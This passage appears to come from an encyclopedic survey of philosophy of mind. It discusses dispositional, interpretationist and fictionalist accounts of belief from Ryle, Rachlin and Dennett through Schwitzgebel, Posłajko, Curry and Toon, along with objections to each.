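Fodor and Churchland disagreed about whether people have beliefs, but they agreed that a belief would have to be an inner state that helps cause what a person does. Other philosophers reject this assumption. They hold that "Mary believes it will rain" is often true, and that it is true because of how Mary acts or would act and, on some versions, how she thinks and feels. On this view, the sentence can be true even if no separate item inside her corresponds to the word "belief".

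### Ryle and the ghost in the machine

The modern form of this idea comes from Gilbert Ryle (1900–76), after whom Sellars named the language of Jones's people. In *Descartes' Myth* (1949), Ryle attacked what he called the "official doctrine", according to which each person lives two lives. Anyone can observe the life of her body, but only she can observe the life of her mind, and other people have to guess at it. This is the inner-place idea of mind plus the claim that the place is not physical. Ryle called it "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". He thought it came from a *category mistake*, which is treating a thing of one type as though it were of another.

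Ryle's best-known example is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The visitor takes the University to be one more institution, but the word refers to the way the others are organised. Someone who watches Mary check the forecast, bring in the washing and pick up her umbrella, and then asks where her belief is, would be making a similar mistake. Ryle also pointed out that it makes no sense to say a shopper bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves, when the pair is just those two gloves. He thought it equally senseless to count bodily processes and mental processes as two sets of events. He accepted that mental processes occur, and gave doing long division and making a joke as examples.

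These comparisons explain what the mistake would be, but they do not show that anyone has made it. To show that someone had, Ryle argued that people could tell sense from nonsense, and prudence from recklessness, long before Descartes wrote about the mind. If those words named hidden events in a private place, nobody could have checked whether they fitted anyone else. For all anyone knew, people who talked nonsense might have had perfectly rational inner lives. Since people did apply the words successfully, they must have been going by something they could observe.

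This is a good argument against a mind that nobody else could ever have evidence of. It is less effective against Fodor or Lewis, because the inner states they propose affect behaviour that anyone can see. People could tell gold from brass by its weight and colour long before they knew about atoms, yet "gold" names a metal with a particular kind of atom. The evidence people use to apply a word may therefore differ from the thing the word names. Much of the later debate is about whether "belief" works the same way.

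Ryle's explanation of how the mistake arose differs from Skinner's. In Ryle's account, Galileo's mechanics seemed to cover everything in space, but Descartes could not accept that human beings were only complicated clockwork. He therefore supposed that intelligent behaviour had causes of another kind, which Ryle called "bits of not-clockwork". Ryle added that theologians had taught similar doctrines about the soul for centuries, and that the myth had been useful to theorists while it was new.

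In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that many mental words name *dispositions*. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, and a glass can be brittle for years without breaking. A skater who believes that the ice is thin is disposed to skate warily, to warn other people, to agree when someone else says so, and to picture what would happen if it gave way. Brittleness shows itself in roughly one way, but a belief can show itself in any number of ways, some of them silent, like picturing the ice giving way.

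Ryle and Skinner had different aims, though writers often class them together. Skinner wanted psychologists to stop using mental terms. *The Search for Cognitive Terminology* records his view that these terms got in the way of better explanations. Ryle accepted the terms, and thought that ordinary people use them correctly but philosophers misdescribe that use. He also did not offer a theory of what causes behaviour. If someone says that Mary took her umbrella because she believed it would rain, Skinner would want to replace the explanation with one about her history, whereas Ryle would accept it and compare it with "the glass broke because it was brittle".

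Attempts to define belief by behaviour alone run into a circle, because an account of a belief has to mention desires and an account of a desire has to mention beliefs. Lewis's method was meant to avoid this circle. Brice Bantegnie, a present-day defender of dispositionalism, agrees that the attempt to do without mental terms cannot succeed. He describes the dispositions in mental language and denies that Ryle ever attempted anything else.

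### Rachlin and patterns over time

The American psychologist Howard Rachlin (1935–2021) thought that psychology needed neither the private events Skinner accepted nor the inner causes that cognitive psychologists look for. In his view, which he called *teleological behaviourism*, mental terms name patterns of outward behaviour that extend over weeks or years. "Teleological" refers to Aristotle's idea that one can explain an act by its end. A man hammers a nail as part of laying a floor, and lays the floor as part of building a house. Rachlin would explain the hammering by the wider activity, not by an event in the man's head.

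The view works well for some words. If a heavy drinker turns down a whisky tonight, nobody can tell from that one refusal whether he has become sober. Only his behaviour over the following months will show it, and examining his brain tonight would be no substitute. Rachlin extended the point to cases that seem much more private. Suppose two people sit motionless while a string quartet plays on the radio, and one is listening while the other is deaf. They behave identically at that moment, so most people would place the difference inside them. Rachlin placed it in what they do at other times. The listener hums the tune afterwards and turns round when someone calls her name.

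This seems to mistake the evidence of hearing for the hearing itself. If the listener died during the slow movement, she would still have heard the first movement. Brief thoughts raise the same problem. Mary might think for two seconds that she has left the oven on, then remember that she has not. She has done nothing that belongs to a pattern, although she *would* have said "the oven is on" if someone had asked her then. Dispositionalists can therefore allow for the thought more easily than Rachlin can.

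Pain is an even harder case. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to show pain but still feel it. Rachlin held that pain too is a pattern of behaviour, so he would have to say that people who never showed pain had none. That is very hard to accept, and it is a reason not to treat belief and pain alike.

### Dennett's real patterns

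Dennett, who studied under Ryle, started from how we predict behaviour. In practice, someone playing chess against a computer predicts its next move by asking what move would be best for an opponent that knows the position and wants to win. She could instead try to predict the move from the physics of the computer's circuits, or from the way its programmers designed it to work. Dennett called her approach the *intentional stance*. It means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way is a believer, whatever is inside it.

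This can sound as though beliefs exist only in the mind of the person making the predictions. In "Real Patterns", Dennett answered with an idea from information theory. A series of digits has a pattern if some exact description of it is shorter than the full list of digits.

For example, a string of 1,000 binary digits might alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, except for ten errors. Listing the digits takes 1,000 bits. A sender could instead state the rule and list the positions of the errors. Ten bits are enough to number 1,024 positions, so listing ten errors takes 100 bits. Even if the rule takes another 50 bits, the message is only 150 bits long, and the receiver can rebuild the whole string from it.

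With 100 errors this method saves nothing, because the addresses alone take 1,000 bits. But the sender could instead give the distance from each error to the next, which is usually small. A good code for these distances needs fewer than five bits per error. The table compares the two methods for errors scattered at random, leaving out the few bits for the rule.

| Errors in 1,000 digits | Bits, with a full address for each error | Bits, with the best possible code (approximate) |
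|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 470 |
| 250 | 2,500 | 810 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

When half the digits are wrong, the rule is useless and the pattern is gone. Dennett made the same point with six blocks of 900 dots, all printed from one striped design with between 1 and 50 per cent noise. Geometry Matters gives a similar example with six checkerboard images, each 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The cleanest compresses to 1 kilobyte, the next to 19, and the noisiest does not compress at all.

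The string with 100 errors also shows why Dennett could call such patterns real. Someone who knew only the first method would wrongly conclude that the string had no usable pattern. A pattern exists if a shorter description exists, even if nobody has thought of it.

Dennett thought that belief ascriptions pick out patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. A list of what Mary would do in every possible situation this morning would be endless. "She believes it will rain and wants to stay dry" covers most of it, and a few exceptions (she left a window open) cover much of the rest. The comparison with the digits is loose, though. The receiver can recover every digit from the message, but nobody can work out from Mary's belief which hand she will use to pick up the umbrella. The rule is also long, since it includes everything people know about how believers behave. But they learn it only once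 and can then apply it to everyone they meet, so describing people by their beliefs is still far shorter than listing what each of them would do.

Two descriptions of the same data can be equally good. One person might describe a string by a simple rule with many exceptions, and another by a more complicated rule with fewer, and the two descriptions might be the same length. The two rules would still predict different digits if the string continued. Dennett accepted that two interpreters might similarly credit a man with different beliefs and be equally successful overall. He thought there would then be "no deeper fact of the matter" about which beliefs the man really had. Fodor would disagree, because he thought the answer depended on which sentences the man's brain had stored.

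### Whether patterns cause anything

Many critics object that a pattern cannot make things happen, as we expect beliefs to do. Dennett's favourite illustration, the mathematician John Conway's game Life, shows why. The game runs on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it was, and all other squares go off. One group of five squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who spots a glider can predict that it will be ten squares further on after forty steps, if nothing gets in its way, without calculating what happens to any single square. But the game's rule applies only to single squares, not to gliders. If beliefs are like gliders, it seems that neurons do all the causing and that "Mary believed it would rain" merely summarises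 the result.

Bruno Mölder, an Estonian philosopher whose own view is close to Dennett's, replies with a distinction from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Suppose a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule struck the glass and broke it, but if that molecule had missed, another would have broken the glass instead. The temperature explains the crack because it more or less guaranteed that some molecule would break the glass. Mölder suggests that Mary's belief is relevant to her act in the same way. We learn from it that some process in her brain was going to get the umbrella into her hand, but not which process.

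This answers the critic if a cause only has to make a difference, but not if it has to directly produce its effect. Belief also raises a problem that the flask does not. If Mary's belief is simply a pattern in what she does, then taking the umbrella is part of the belief, and it is odd to say that something causes a part of itself. Bantegnie accepts this, saying that the act is part of what having the belief consists in, rather than an effect of it, and that "because she believed it would rain" does not give a cause.

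Philosophers also disagree about whether ordinary speakers mean to give a cause when they explain an action by a belief. Frances Egan argued in 1995 that "she quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" looks just like "the fire started because the electrical system was overloaded", so anyone who reads the two differently has to justify doing so. Bantegnie replies that "because" often introduces something other than a cause, as in "7 is prime because it is divisible only by 1 and itself". Posłajko, who sides with Egan, answers that explanations like this one are true a priori, whereas Mary could easily have left the umbrella at home.

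His answer does not apply to the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example, "the glass broke because it was fragile", since a fragile glass may well survive a fall. Joanna Komorowska-Mach, another contributor to the Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski collection, adds that people say branches break because it is windy without supposing there is a thing called windiness. Saying that someone acted because of a belief therefore does not show that the belief is a separate inner cause.

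### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

Schwitzgebel has worked out a dispositional view in more detail than most. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), he argues that whether someone believes something depends only on facts near the surface, not on the kind of machinery that produces them. Ryle's followers and Dennett's could agree with that, but Schwitzgebel counts more as surface than they usually do. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous has *behavioural* dispositions, such as refusing to wear them. She also has *phenomenal* dispositions, such as feeling revolted at the sight of them, and *cognitive* ones, such as thinking less of a friend's taste after seeing him in a pair.

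These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. She may say nothing to a sensitive friend who is proud of his purchase. She might even wear a pair herself to put off an unwelcome suitor, which would be a sign that she has the belief.

The cognitive dispositions seem to make the account circular again, because we cannot describe them without mentioning other beliefs. Schwitzgebel answers with Lewis's method of defining a whole set of terms at once, which leaves only the terms for behaviour and conscious experience undefined. The account therefore takes felt states for granted, and someone who doubted that anyone feels revulsion could not accept it as it stands.

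Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. To be an extravert is to be inclined to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Extraverts' brains must differ somehow from other people's, but that difference is not what "extravert" means. A person with the same inclinations and a very unusual brain would be just as extraverted.

To make an intuitive case for treating belief in the same way, he imagines an alien whose insides are as unlike ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, utters what seems to be an insult in its own language, and from then on thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say that the alien finds plaid dungarees hideous. If a creature had our internal organisation but none of these reactions in any circumstances, most people would say that it didn't find them hideous.

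When the dispositions are mixed, judgements become uncertain. A paralysed man who feels horror at the dungarees but cannot move clearly has the belief. It is much less clear what to say about someone who avoids and criticises them but, on seeing them, experiences only the sound of a trumpet. Schwitzgebel would expect this uncertainty, because he thinks believing comes in degrees and has borderline cases. On his view, the question of whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley had been assassinated need not have an answer. Stich counted such cases against the concept of belief, but Schwitzgebel thinks they are no more a problem for it than people who are only somewhat extraverted are for the concept of extraversion. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which finds all its replies in a giant table, does not help Schwitzgebel, because it leads many people to think that internal workings do matter.

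Schwitzgebel also offers a pragmatic defence. People want to know what a friend believes because they want to know what she will do, feel and conclude. If we reserved "belief" for creatures with our machinery and invented "schmelief" for creatures with the same dispositions but different machinery, we would soon need a third word for what the two had in common, and for most purposes we would use only that word.

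Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that a view of this sort is unscientific because a proper science of belief has to describe the mechanisms that produce the dispositions. Schwitzgebel does not object to studying the mechanisms, but he says this would produce a science of belief in humans, or perhaps in mammals, and not of belief in general. Personality psychologists study dispositions, and nobody calls that unscientific. He adds that people who think of beliefs as stored items face questions that seem empty, such as how many beliefs a person has.

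That defends the study of dispositions well enough, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's best argument is about explanation. If the man in their cheesecake example has two conflicting beliefs stored in his brain, we can explain why his behaviour splits as it does, whereas a superficialist who calls him an in-between case has only described the split. Schwitzgebel can accept this explanation if he says that the stored items produce the man's mixed dispositions but are not themselves beliefs. The two sides would then agree about the psychology but not about which part of it to call "belief".

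### Existing without being real

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko holds that beliefs exist but are not real. By "exist" he means only that people sometimes meet the ordinary conditions for having a belief. Geologists call a rock a boulder if it is more than 25.6 centimetres across, and there are plenty of rocks that size, so boulders exist in this sense. Similarly, if Mary says that it will rain, answers "yes" when someone asks, and prepares for a wet day, then she believes that it will rain, so there is at least one belief.

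He sets a higher standard for reality, based on Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. The members of a real category must resemble each other in ways that go beyond its definition, the category must play a part in causal explanations, and more basic facts must be able to explain it, at least in part. He illustrates this with valves and predators in his reply in the Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski collection. Both words describe what something does, not what it is made of. Valves have little in common besides being valves, whereas predators apparently share many features that you could not infer from the word. Posłajko thinks that people who believe the same thing are more like valves. His reasons are that psychologists have no agreed test for belief and use the word for several things, that beliefs sorted by their content do not seem to be what causes behaviour, and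 that nobody has explained in physical terms how a state gets its content.

Posłajko also thinks that ordinary people are partly mistaken about beliefs, because they take them to be inner causes. Mölder sees a tension in this view. If the everyday concept of belief requires inner causes and there are none, everyday statements about beliefs are false and Posłajko is an eliminativist. But if people revise the concept as he recommends, so that it no longer requires inner causes, it will fit the facts and he will be a modest realist.

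Posłajko answers that the concept has two parts. People decide whether to say "Mary believes it" by what she says and does, and then they infer that something inside her is responsible. He thinks only the inference is wrong, so people can still be right about what Mary believes, just as people who thought the Sun went round the Earth were often right about when it would rise. This seems a reasonable defence, but it depends on his claim about what ordinary people infer, which Curry disputes and Posłajko himself calls the riskiest part of the book. As Bantegnie points out, the claim also doesn't affect whether beliefs are real by Posłajko's own standard. Posłajko replies that he included it to preserve Churchland's idea that people are somehow wrong about their own minds, and he admits that not everyone will share this aim.

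### Whether belief is a social kind

Curry accepts Posłajko's definition of reality and argues that beliefs meet it. In his example, Alicja knows that her friends Jan and Lena both think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. She can predict that they will bet on the team and be bewildered if it fails, even though their brains may not be similar in any interesting way. Curry compares beliefs with poisons, which share no chemical property but have similar effects on living things. Doctors do not find the category arbitrary, though chemists might. Jan and Lena both fit Alicja's model of someone who expects Poland to qualify, and Curry thinks this is enough to make belief a natural kind of a social sort.

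Curry raises the obvious objection that accusations of witchcraft had terrible effects although there were no witches, so the effects of calling people believers do not show that belief is real. He replies that those accusations were never true, whereas Alicja will win money by predicting her friends' bets only if she is right about what they believe. Something about Jan and Lena has to explain her success.

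Posłajko answers that a category can truly apply to people and still tell us very little about them. For example, some heads of state are ceremonial figures and others are near-dictators, and hardly any surprising generalisation covers them all. He thinks the role of a believer tells us just as little, since people who agree that the sea is cold may respond in opposite ways.

Truth and predictive value are different, but we can infer a great deal from knowing that someone is a head of state if we also know her country's constitution. Alicja can likewise infer a great deal from Jan's belief because she also knows that he likes to bet, so her success counts against Posłajko's view.

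On Curry's view, to believe something is to live in a pattern that fits the model of some actual person who ascribes beliefs. So Jan's belief is about Poland because someone like Alicja represents him as having a belief about Poland. But then something must make Alicja's own state about Poland, which is the problem that the comparison with money raised. If her state is about Poland because someone else interprets her, the explanation never ends. Curry acknowledges that he has postponed this problem. He assumes that people who ascribe beliefs can represent things, and he leaves it to others to explain how. His account of belief therefore relies on mental representation at a deeper level, as a realist like Fodor would be quick to point out.

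Mölder gives interpretation a different role. He holds that Mary has whatever beliefs a *canonical* ascription would give her. Such an ascription fits all the evidence about her behaviour, surroundings and background into a coherent whole, and nobody would have reason to revise it. On this view, actual interpreters can make mistakes, no interpreter has to be all-knowing, and Mary can have a belief that nobody has noticed. Posłajko asks what interpretation adds, since we don't say that boulders depend on the people who classify them. Mölder replies that anyone can settle whether a rock is a boulder by measuring it, but no fixed procedure settles what a person believes. Posłajko suspects that this shows only that beliefs are harder to detect than boulders, which many philosophers who are not interpretationists would accept.

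Zawidzki thinks Posłajko has looked for the basis of belief in the wrong place. Even if no mechanism in the brain corresponds to beliefs, something else may keep the pattern of behaviour stable. One possibility, which he takes from Dennett, is natural selection, because animals that act sensibly on what they perceive tend to survive.

Another possibility, inspired by the American philosopher Robert Brandom, is that believing something is like taking on a commitment. If a man says that Cleveland is north of Columbus, other people expect him to agree that Columbus is south of Cleveland and will correct him if he does not. If he says that his team will lose and then bets on it to win, they may conclude that they were wrong about his belief, but they can also tell him to explain himself or change his bet. People don't treat other hypotheses this way. When a COVID test comes back negative, a doctor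 may reconsider the diagnosis but does not ask the patient to conform to it. This pressure to be consistent would help make people predictable, but it would not explain how a baby or a dog can expect food, since neither has made a commitment in words.

Bantegnie's suggestion is the easiest to test. A belief consists of many dispositions, and psychologists could find out whether these regularly occur together. Neuroscientists could find out whether the same feature of the brain underlies them in everyone who has the belief. Bantegnie thinks that if either turned out to be true, beliefs would be real, even though they are dispositions. Posłajko agrees that he had overlooked this possibility and that such findings would support realism, but he says there is very little evidence for them so far. He treats anti-realism as the default until there is more evidence, while Curry sees no reason to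 start from there.

### What depends on the word "real"

Some of this dispute is verbal. Posłajko and Schwitzgebel both think that Mary believes it will rain, that her dispositions make this true, and that it requires no separate brain state with the content "it will rain". Posłajko calls her belief unreal because he reserves "real" for categories like "predator". Schwitzgebel thinks everyday categories such as "fish", which biologists do not treat as a single natural group, are real enough. This difference would not lead them to expect different results from an experiment. They also differ less from fictionalists such as Adam Toon than the labels suggest, although Toon does not think talk of inner states is literally true.

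Bantegnie's questions are factual rather than verbal, because a person who says it will rain may or may not also reliably bring in the washing and put off painting the fence. If such behaviours strongly tended to occur together, Posłajko would be closer to the realists by his own standard.

Schwitzgebel's disagreement with Fodor and Lewis is also substantive. If separate processes in Mary's brain made her take the umbrella and say "yes" to a question about rain, Lewis would have trouble finding a state to call her belief. Schwitzgebel could still say that she believed it would rain, as long as the two processes kept her words, acts and feelings consistent with one another. Suppose a surgeon could remove her expectation of rain by changing one small part of her brain, without changing her other beliefs. Fodor's theory gives a reason to expect that something like this is possible in principle.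 Schwitzgebel could accept the result, but he would regard it as a discovery about how human brains happen to produce the pattern. He would still say that an alien with no such removable state could expect rain.

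## The mind as a useful fiction

Even if Mary's belief that it will rain consists of dispositions, people rarely talk about one another's dispositions. They say that Mary has made a mental note of the forecast, or that it is at the back of her mind. In *Mind as Metaphor*, the British philosopher Adam Toon (2023) takes this way of talking as a guide to our whole concept of mind. He argues that people project familiar public things, above all speech and writing, onto an imagined inner world. Toon therefore finds the ghost in the machine in ordinary speech, while Ryle blamed philosophers for it. In *Defending mental fictionalism*, Toon (2025) restates his view that the inner world does not exist, but that talking as if it did lets people make sense of what others do. Wallace (2007) had set out an early form of this position, mental fictionalism, and Toon has worked out one version in detail.

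### True within a game

Toon's main tool is a theory of make-believe by the American philosopher Kendall Walton, which Toon first applied to the mind in *Fictionalism and the folk* (2016). When children play with a doll, Walton calls the doll a *prop* and the rules of the game *principles of generation*. One rule might be that when the doll's eyes are closed, the players are to imagine that the baby is asleep. If Anna says "She's sleeping now!", she only pretends to report on a baby, but she also tells the others that the doll's eyes are closed. If they are open, she is wrong. What is correct within the game depends on the prop and the rules, so the baby can be asleep before any of the children has noticed.

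These children care about the baby, not the doll itself. In other games, people use the make-believe to describe the prop. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot wants to tell us about Italy. Walton calls this kind of make-believe *prop-oriented*, and he thinks many metaphors work this way.

Toon thinks that talk about beliefs does too, with people as the props. The podcast episode *Adam Toon, "Mind As Metaphor"* gives the example "John thinks the plant needs water". Suppose Ruth says this. According to Toon, her sentence literally means that something inside John has this content, like a line in a private notebook, but Ruth only pretends to assert that. The unwritten rules of the game are roughly that if a man has looked at a drooping plant and is now looking for the watering can, we are to imagine such a line in his notebook. By pretending, Ruth indicates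 that John's behaviour makes the pretence appropriate, and so she does assert something about him. She would have been wrong if he had walked past with a full can, muttering that he had overwatered the plant last week.

| What the speaker says | What she pretends to assert | What she really asserts |
|---|---|---|
| "She's sleeping now!" | A baby is asleep. | The doll's eyes are closed. |
| "Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot." | A town stands on a giant boot. | Crotone is on the south coast, roughly between Capo Colonna and Taranto. |
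| "John thinks the plant needs water." | John has an inner note with this content. | John is in a state that makes it right to pretend this. |

We can say where Crotone is without mentioning boots, but nobody has managed to describe John's belief in literal terms, because what he does also depends on his other beliefs and desires. Toon points out that some metaphors have no literal paraphrase. For example, we can't state exactly what a man does that shows he has a chip on his shoulder. Toon also thinks the metaphor shows why such different acts belong together, because we would expect all of them from someone with "the plant needs water" written in a notebook that guided his actions.

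But a notebook guides only a person who reads it, trusts it and wants something. If John decides that his diary is out of date, he will leave the can where it is. We can't know what to expect of a man with a notebook unless we already know how people with beliefs and desires behave. Toon could reply that children learn this by watching adults use lists and diaries. In that case, though, they can already recognise much of the pattern the notebook was supposed to reveal.

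Toon's position has also shifted. In 2016 he left open whether people have the inner states they pretend to have, and he held that a true believer would need the right inner organisation. In later papers he holds that John has his belief because of how he behaves, and would have it even if nobody were there to describe him. He treats only the inner notebook as a fiction. This view is close to Dennett's, and Toon mainly adds an account of how people talk about the patterns.

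### Where Toon parts from Skinner

Toon and Skinner agree that people made up the inner world and modelled it on public things. In Skinner's example, a juror weighs evidence as a grocer weighs potatoes, and in Toon's, John consults an inner notebook as he might consult a real one. Neither thinks that people made up pain. In an interview with Mölder (2023), *Inner World as a Useful Fiction*, Toon said that people feel their pains directly and in a sense cannot be mistaken about them. He thinks the error is to suppose that beliefs are inner states of a similar kind.

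Skinner and Toon disagree about what the invention was for. Skinner thought it was a false explanation that psychologists should replace. Toon retells Sellars's story of Jones so that Jones offers his neighbours a metaphor instead of a theory. Jones suggests that they talk as if people had silent speech inside them, but warns them that there is no such thing. In Toon's version, the mistake comes only when a philosopher takes the metaphor literally, so there is no reason to stop using it. Toon even calls it a story that we cannot avoid telling. *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia* (Gough, 2025) disputes this on historical grounds.

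Toon says that behaviourists do not take the metaphor seriously enough. This is a fair complaint against anyone who tried to translate mental words into behavioural ones, but Skinner wanted to replace mental words. Toon classes him as a methodological behaviourist, a position Skinner rejected. Skinner could accept that the metaphor is useful in everyday life and still ask psychologists to do without it, as astronomers do without "sunrise". Toon would answer that scientists also rely on fictions, such as frictionless surfaces.

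### Demeter and Parent

Toon tentatively presents his view as a description of what ordinary speakers already do. By his report, the Hungarian philosopher Tamás Demeter describes folk psychology differently, as a device for expressing the interpreter's own emotional reactions. Toon thinks Ruth's remark is true or false depending on John, whereas on Demeter's account it expresses how John strikes Ruth. Demeter's account is easier to accept for "John is heartless" than for "John thinks the plant needs water", which Ruth could say without reacting to him in any particular way.

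In *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, Ted Parent (2024) recommends that eliminativists add a prefix to mental talk wherever they cannot do without it. The prefix would work as it does for "Santa Claus wears a red suit", which is true if we understand it as "According to common folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit". Folklore contains nothing about particular people such as John, so the story needs general principles. For example, from the principle "the winner of a contest believes that he is the winner, other things being equal" and the election result, one can derive that Biden believes that Trump lost.

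Parent thinks this also helps eliminativists with a problem Boghossian raised. If no sentence represents anything, it is hard to see how neuroscience could be closer to the facts than talk of beliefs. Parent answers that "some actions are caused by beliefs" counts as true if it follows from the story, whereas "GABA is present at the synapse" counts as true if GABA, a chemical messenger in the brain, is present there. He accepts, however, that such an eliminativist cannot be a realist in the full sense about anything, including GABA.

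Toon had objected to earlier versions of the prefix view on the grounds that when we talk about John, we care about John, not about the contents of a folk theory. He also pointed out that unconscious desires may have entered the folk theory only with Freud, yet we would not say that nobody would have had such desires without Freud's writings. Parent is proposing a new usage, so evidence about what speakers now mean does not count against his proposal. But the fact that something follows from a story gives Ruth no reason to expect John to fetch the can, unless the story is accurate about what people do.

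### Cognitive collapse

Critics think that fictionalism undermines itself, an objection known as *cognitive collapse*. Toon holds that people talk about inner states by pretending, but pretending seems to involve imagining, which is a mental state. If imagining is real, Toon needs a reason for treating believing differently, and if it is also a fiction, it is unclear how anyone could pretend at all. Eliminativists are also accused of undermining themselves, but only by the act of asserting their view. Toon thinks the fictionalist's problem is worse, because pretending is part of the view itself.

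In *Fictionalism and intentionality* (2022), Toon first considers an easy answer. He accepts that behaviour has real patterns, so he could count imagining as one of them. This removes the contradiction, but the account is still circular. If all talk of mental states is pretence, and pretence consists in imagining, the account cannot explain talk of imagining.

He therefore treats pretence as a public activity with rules, like putting on a play. At the end of a long tour, an actor playing Inspector Goole in J. B. Priestley's *An Inspector Calls* may be thinking about his weekend and no longer imagining anything about Goole, but he is still pretending to be Goole. People can also believe what they pretend. Children who growl while playing at bears may well believe that bears growl, as Toon notes in *The story of the ghost in the machine*.

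These examples show that someone can pretend for a while without imagining or disbelieving anything relevant, but not that creatures who never imagined or believed anything could pretend. A parrot that had learned Goole's lines could recite them on stage without pretending to be an inspector. Toon can say that the parrot is not taking part in the practice of theatre, but he has to explain what taking part is without mentioning what actors understand. Walton's definition does not help, because it explains pretending in terms of what players are supposed to imagine. Toon admits that he has no theory of pretence to replace it.

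### How public words get their meaning

Toon needs language to be independent of thought in the same way. An inner notebook can be a metaphor based on real notebooks only if the words in real notebooks do not get their meaning from inner states. He therefore rejects a simple version of the philosopher Paul Grice's theory, according to which a speaker means that it is raining if she intends her words to make the hearer believe that it is. For Toon, believing something is often partly a matter of what one would say, so explaining the meaning of words by beliefs would be circular.

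The circle affects only beliefs that require language. A dog can know where it lives, but nothing it does could convince us that it thinks inequality threatens liberal democracy. Toon can therefore assume the simpler states without circularity, and he does so in a sketch adapted from the American philosopher John Haugeland. In it, the ancestors of Jones's people cannot yet talk, but they tend to copy one another, reward those who conform and punish those who do not. Customs develop, including right and wrong ways to use tools. A screwdriver, for example, is for turning screws. Some customs involve sounds and marks, which also come to have right and wrong uses. Toon says that meaning is, to a first approximation, this norm-governed use.

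The sketch explains how a sound could have a correct use, but not how it could be about something. A screwdriver is for turning screws without being about screws, and "hello" has a correct use although it is neither true nor false. Toon adds that some sounds might be for naming things, but naming is part of what he has to explain. He told Mölder that the disadvantage he feels most strongly is that his view relies on a controversial theory of meaning without giving any reason to accept it. Realists face a similar problem, since they have no agreed account of how inner states get their content. The reply to cognitive collapse therefore leaves fictionalism incomplete but not contradictory, and Toon claims no more than that.

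Toon argues that written notes are real representations and inner ones are not, because words and maps represent things through social conventions, and no convention governs what is inside the head. The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger distinguished assumptions that are merely false, such as the absence of friction, from "real fictions", which make no sense if we take them literally. Toon counts inner representations, like angry clouds, as real fictions.

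That goes too far, because Sellars's Jones, who said that thoughts involved no hidden tongue, could equally have said that they involved no conventions. Toon allows that someone may yet develop a coherent technical notion of inner representation, though he thinks the project has stalled and doubts that such states would count as beliefs. He also points out that literal questions about beliefs sound silly, and that asking whether John's belief is on the left or right side of his skull is like asking which shoulder someone's chip is on. But it is just as silly to ask where in Ann's body her extraversion is, and we do not conclude that calling her an extravert is a metaphor. The silliness suggests that a belief is not a small object in the head, which dispositionalists would also expect.

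### Ross's criticism

Ross, in *Mental Fictionalism*, objects that folk psychology can be wrong in a way that the rules of a game cannot. If the children decide that closed eyes mean sleep, nobody can tell them they are wrong. But people who ask whether elephants can feel sad may study elephants and end up with a better idea of sadness, rather than settle the question by consulting the idea they already have. Amber Ross makes the related point that no research will reveal the colour of a character's socks if the novelist never mentions it, whereas an unclear question about a mind may get an answer once people learn more or sharpen their concepts.

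Toon has a partial answer, because he models his account on the game of seeing Italy as a boot, not on playing with a doll. A game can describe something well or badly, and a boot describes Italy better than a teapot would. Ross replies that Toon must then say what the game helps us to understand, a demand that Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2020) make in *Folk stories*. Seeing a folded sheet of paper as an aeroplane helps us to understand how it flies, but it is harder to say what imagining a notebook behind John's behaviour helps us to understand about it.

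Ross suggests that Toon could compare folk psychology with fantasy. Children acting out the Narnia stories can pretend that a sweet is enchanted without knowing how the enchantment works. The comparison would show that people can keep pretending without an explanation, but not why pretending would help them predict what John will do. She prefers to drop the fiction and treat beliefs as real patterns at a higher level of description than neurons. Toon accepts the patterns too, so the two disagree mainly about whether everyday talk of them is metaphorical.

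### Why a fiction should predict so well

Srivastava (2025), reviewing Toon's book in *Rethinking Mental Language*, doubts that fictionalism can account for the success of neuroscientists' models of inner representation. Toon's general answer is that false models often predict well. For example, physicists treat the pendulum of a grandfather clock as a point with mass but no size.

In that case they can also say why the fiction works. Suppose the pendulum is a solid ball of radius *r* on a very light rod, with its centre a distance *L* below the pivot. Each small swing takes √(1 + 2*r*²/5*L*²) times as long as the point-mass model predicts. If *r* is 2 centimetres and *L* is 1 metre, the difference is about 0.008 per cent, or seven seconds a day. The model predicts well because the ball's size hardly matters, and the formula shows when it would begin to matter. Nobody has a comparable account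 of which facts about John the inner notebook approximates.

In *Mental fact and mental fiction*, Crane and Farkas start to explain why such predictions work. They hold that when we ascribe beliefs and desires, we give a simplified model of all of a person's dispositions to think, want and feel. Ruth's sentence would then predict well for the same reason a good sketch map does. But the dispositions it simplifies are real features of John's psychology, so this explanation depends little on the fiction itself.

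*Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025), a commentary on Toon's book, treats the pretence as a shared practice of imagining that becomes part of people's habits and material surroundings. This fits Toon's reply to cognitive collapse, because imagining becomes something a community does and not only a private act. The idea of a shared practice also suggests one possible explanation for what the commentary calls folk psychology's "mysterious success". People who keep diaries, write lists and have to answer for what they say they think may come to behave more as the fiction describes. But this doesn't explain why we can predict where a lost dog will go by supposing that it knows the way home, since the dog does none of these things.

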